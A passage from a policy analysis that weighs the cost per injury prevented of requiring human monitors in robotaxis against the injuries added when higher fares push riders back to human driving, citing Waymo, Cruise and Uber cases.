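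To judge whether supervision is worth its cost, Freedman and colleagues used federal estimates, in 2016 dollars, of about $12,000 for a crash with a minor injury, $275,000 for a severe one and $1.5 million for a death. Those amounts leave out much of what people would pay to avoid being hurt, so the researchers also used a threshold of $140,000 for each additional year of healthy life. By that standard, spending $1 million to prevent an injury is worthwhile only if the average injury takes about seven years of healthy life from its victim. At $30 million, the loss would have to be more than 200 years. About 98 percent of the nonfatal injury crashes in their model were minor.

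Counting deaths as well as injuries wouldn't justify permanently requiring supervision of a safe fleet. Human drivers cause roughly one death for every 56 injuries, so most of the money would still go toward preventing minor injuries.

Preventing an injury costs much less in a new fleet with bad software. If the fleet would injure people at ten times the human rate and monitors prevented half of those injuries, a person in every car would cost about $1 million per injury prevented, even at the upper-bound price of $3.78 a mile. The total cost would also be small. Round-the-clock monitors for ten cars cost about $2.6 million a year, compared with $786 million for 3,000 cars. At $3.78 a mile, California's 50,000 test miles with a safety driver cost about $189,000, and the two million miles in San Francisco's proposed framework would cost $7.6 million.

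### What cost per injury leaves out

A monitor in the driver's seat helps most when a stuck car blocks an emergency crew, but the table doesn't include that benefit. A city could calculate how much these monitors cost per hour of road blockage they prevent and compare that with the cost of stationing more technicians nearby.

Some of the monitors' wages would also replace other spending, because a company with a driver in each car would need fewer technicians and remote agents. The wages are also income for the monitors, which matters to supporters who want the rule partly for its jobs. The cost to society is the other work the monitors could have done.

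Monitors can also get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes the insurance institute studied were empty, and a permanent monitor would have put someone in each of those empty cars. If monitors can prevent only about one crash in six, their own injuries could offset part of the benefit.

The effect of supervision on public trust is even harder to estimate. Some passengers would presumably feel safer with a person aboard, while others choose robotaxis because they don't want one. One man told KSAT that his son liked Waymo because he didn't have to talk to a driver. In Obi's survey of people in states with robotaxi services, 63 percent said they were comfortable with automated vehicles, up from 35 percent in the spring of 2025. Waymo carried passengers without monitors throughout that period, so trust can evidently grow without them, but the survey doesn't show whether it would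 have grown faster with them.

### Does slowing robotaxis down cost lives?

Supervision could also cause injuries if it keeps safe cars off the road. In Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), the physicians Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol urge governments to clear a regulatory path for automated vehicles. Their open letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed, relies on the 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, which found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Digital Journal describes a similar argument from the RAND Corporation, that waiting for small improvements in cars already safer than human drivers puts more lives at risk.

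Suppose human drivers injure 75 people per 100 million miles, driverless taxis injure 15, and monitors would prevent one in six of those 15 injuries. Monitoring would then prevent 2.5 injuries per 100 million taxi miles, leaving 12.5. But the monitors' wages raise fares, so the company gives fewer rides. If people drive those miles themselves, every 100 million miles that shifts back to them adds 62.5 injuries. Requiring monitors therefore does more harm than good once it cuts robotaxi driving by more than 4 percent. A requirement that costs more than the median fare would almost certainly cut it by far more.

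The conclusion holds only if robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* calls their safety advantages "aspirational" and unproven. That is now too pessimistic about Waymo's injury record, but nobody has shown that every company's robotaxis reduce injuries, and there is still too little evidence about deaths. If a fleet is only as safe as human drivers, delaying it causes no additional deaths. Waymo's record therefore can't justify letting another company's untested software run without a monitor.

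How people would travel if they couldn't get a robotaxi also matters. Smith and Wansley point out that people have always used a mix of travel modes, many of them shared. Some would take a bus or stay at home. Nunes and colleagues expect cheaper robotaxis to create trips that nobody would otherwise have made. If only half of the lost robotaxi miles became human driving, and the other half caused no injuries, the break-even point in the example would rise from 4 to 10 percent, which is still a small reduction in robotaxi miles for such an expensive rule.

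Fewer lives are at stake today than the rhetoric suggests. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* contrasts the Waymo cars that stalled without crashing in the San Francisco blackout with the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. But human drivers cover vastly more miles. APM Research Lab puts the national average at about 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving as much as Waymo's fleet did in early 2026 would cause two or three deaths a year, or about 17 if the fleet grew to 20,000 cars, Waymo's target for the end of 2027. The argument is mostly about future growth, and a rule that delays this growth by a few months does much less harm than one that stops it permanently.

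Supporters of supervision can reply that an early disaster might delay the technology longer than any rule would. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits after one crash and later closed. On this view, supervising a few cars at the start is a small burden that reduces the risk to the whole industry.

Whether supervision is worthwhile as insurance against a terrible crash depends on how much it reduces driving. Suppose such a crash would stop a fleet for one year out of five, eliminating 20 percent of its driving. A permanent rule that reduced driving by 5 percent would have to lower the chance of the crash by 25 percentage points to break even. A short probationary period that reduced driving by 1 percent would have to lower it by only 5 points. These numbers are invented, but a temporary rule for a small fleet clearly has to achieve much less to be worthwhile.

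History only partly supports the reply. Uber had a safety driver aboard in the Tempe crash and still stopped testing for about nine months, so a monitor doesn't always prevent a crash or the backlash to it. Cruise's failure did not stop its main competitor, Waymo, which kept its permits and had about 4,000 cars three years later.
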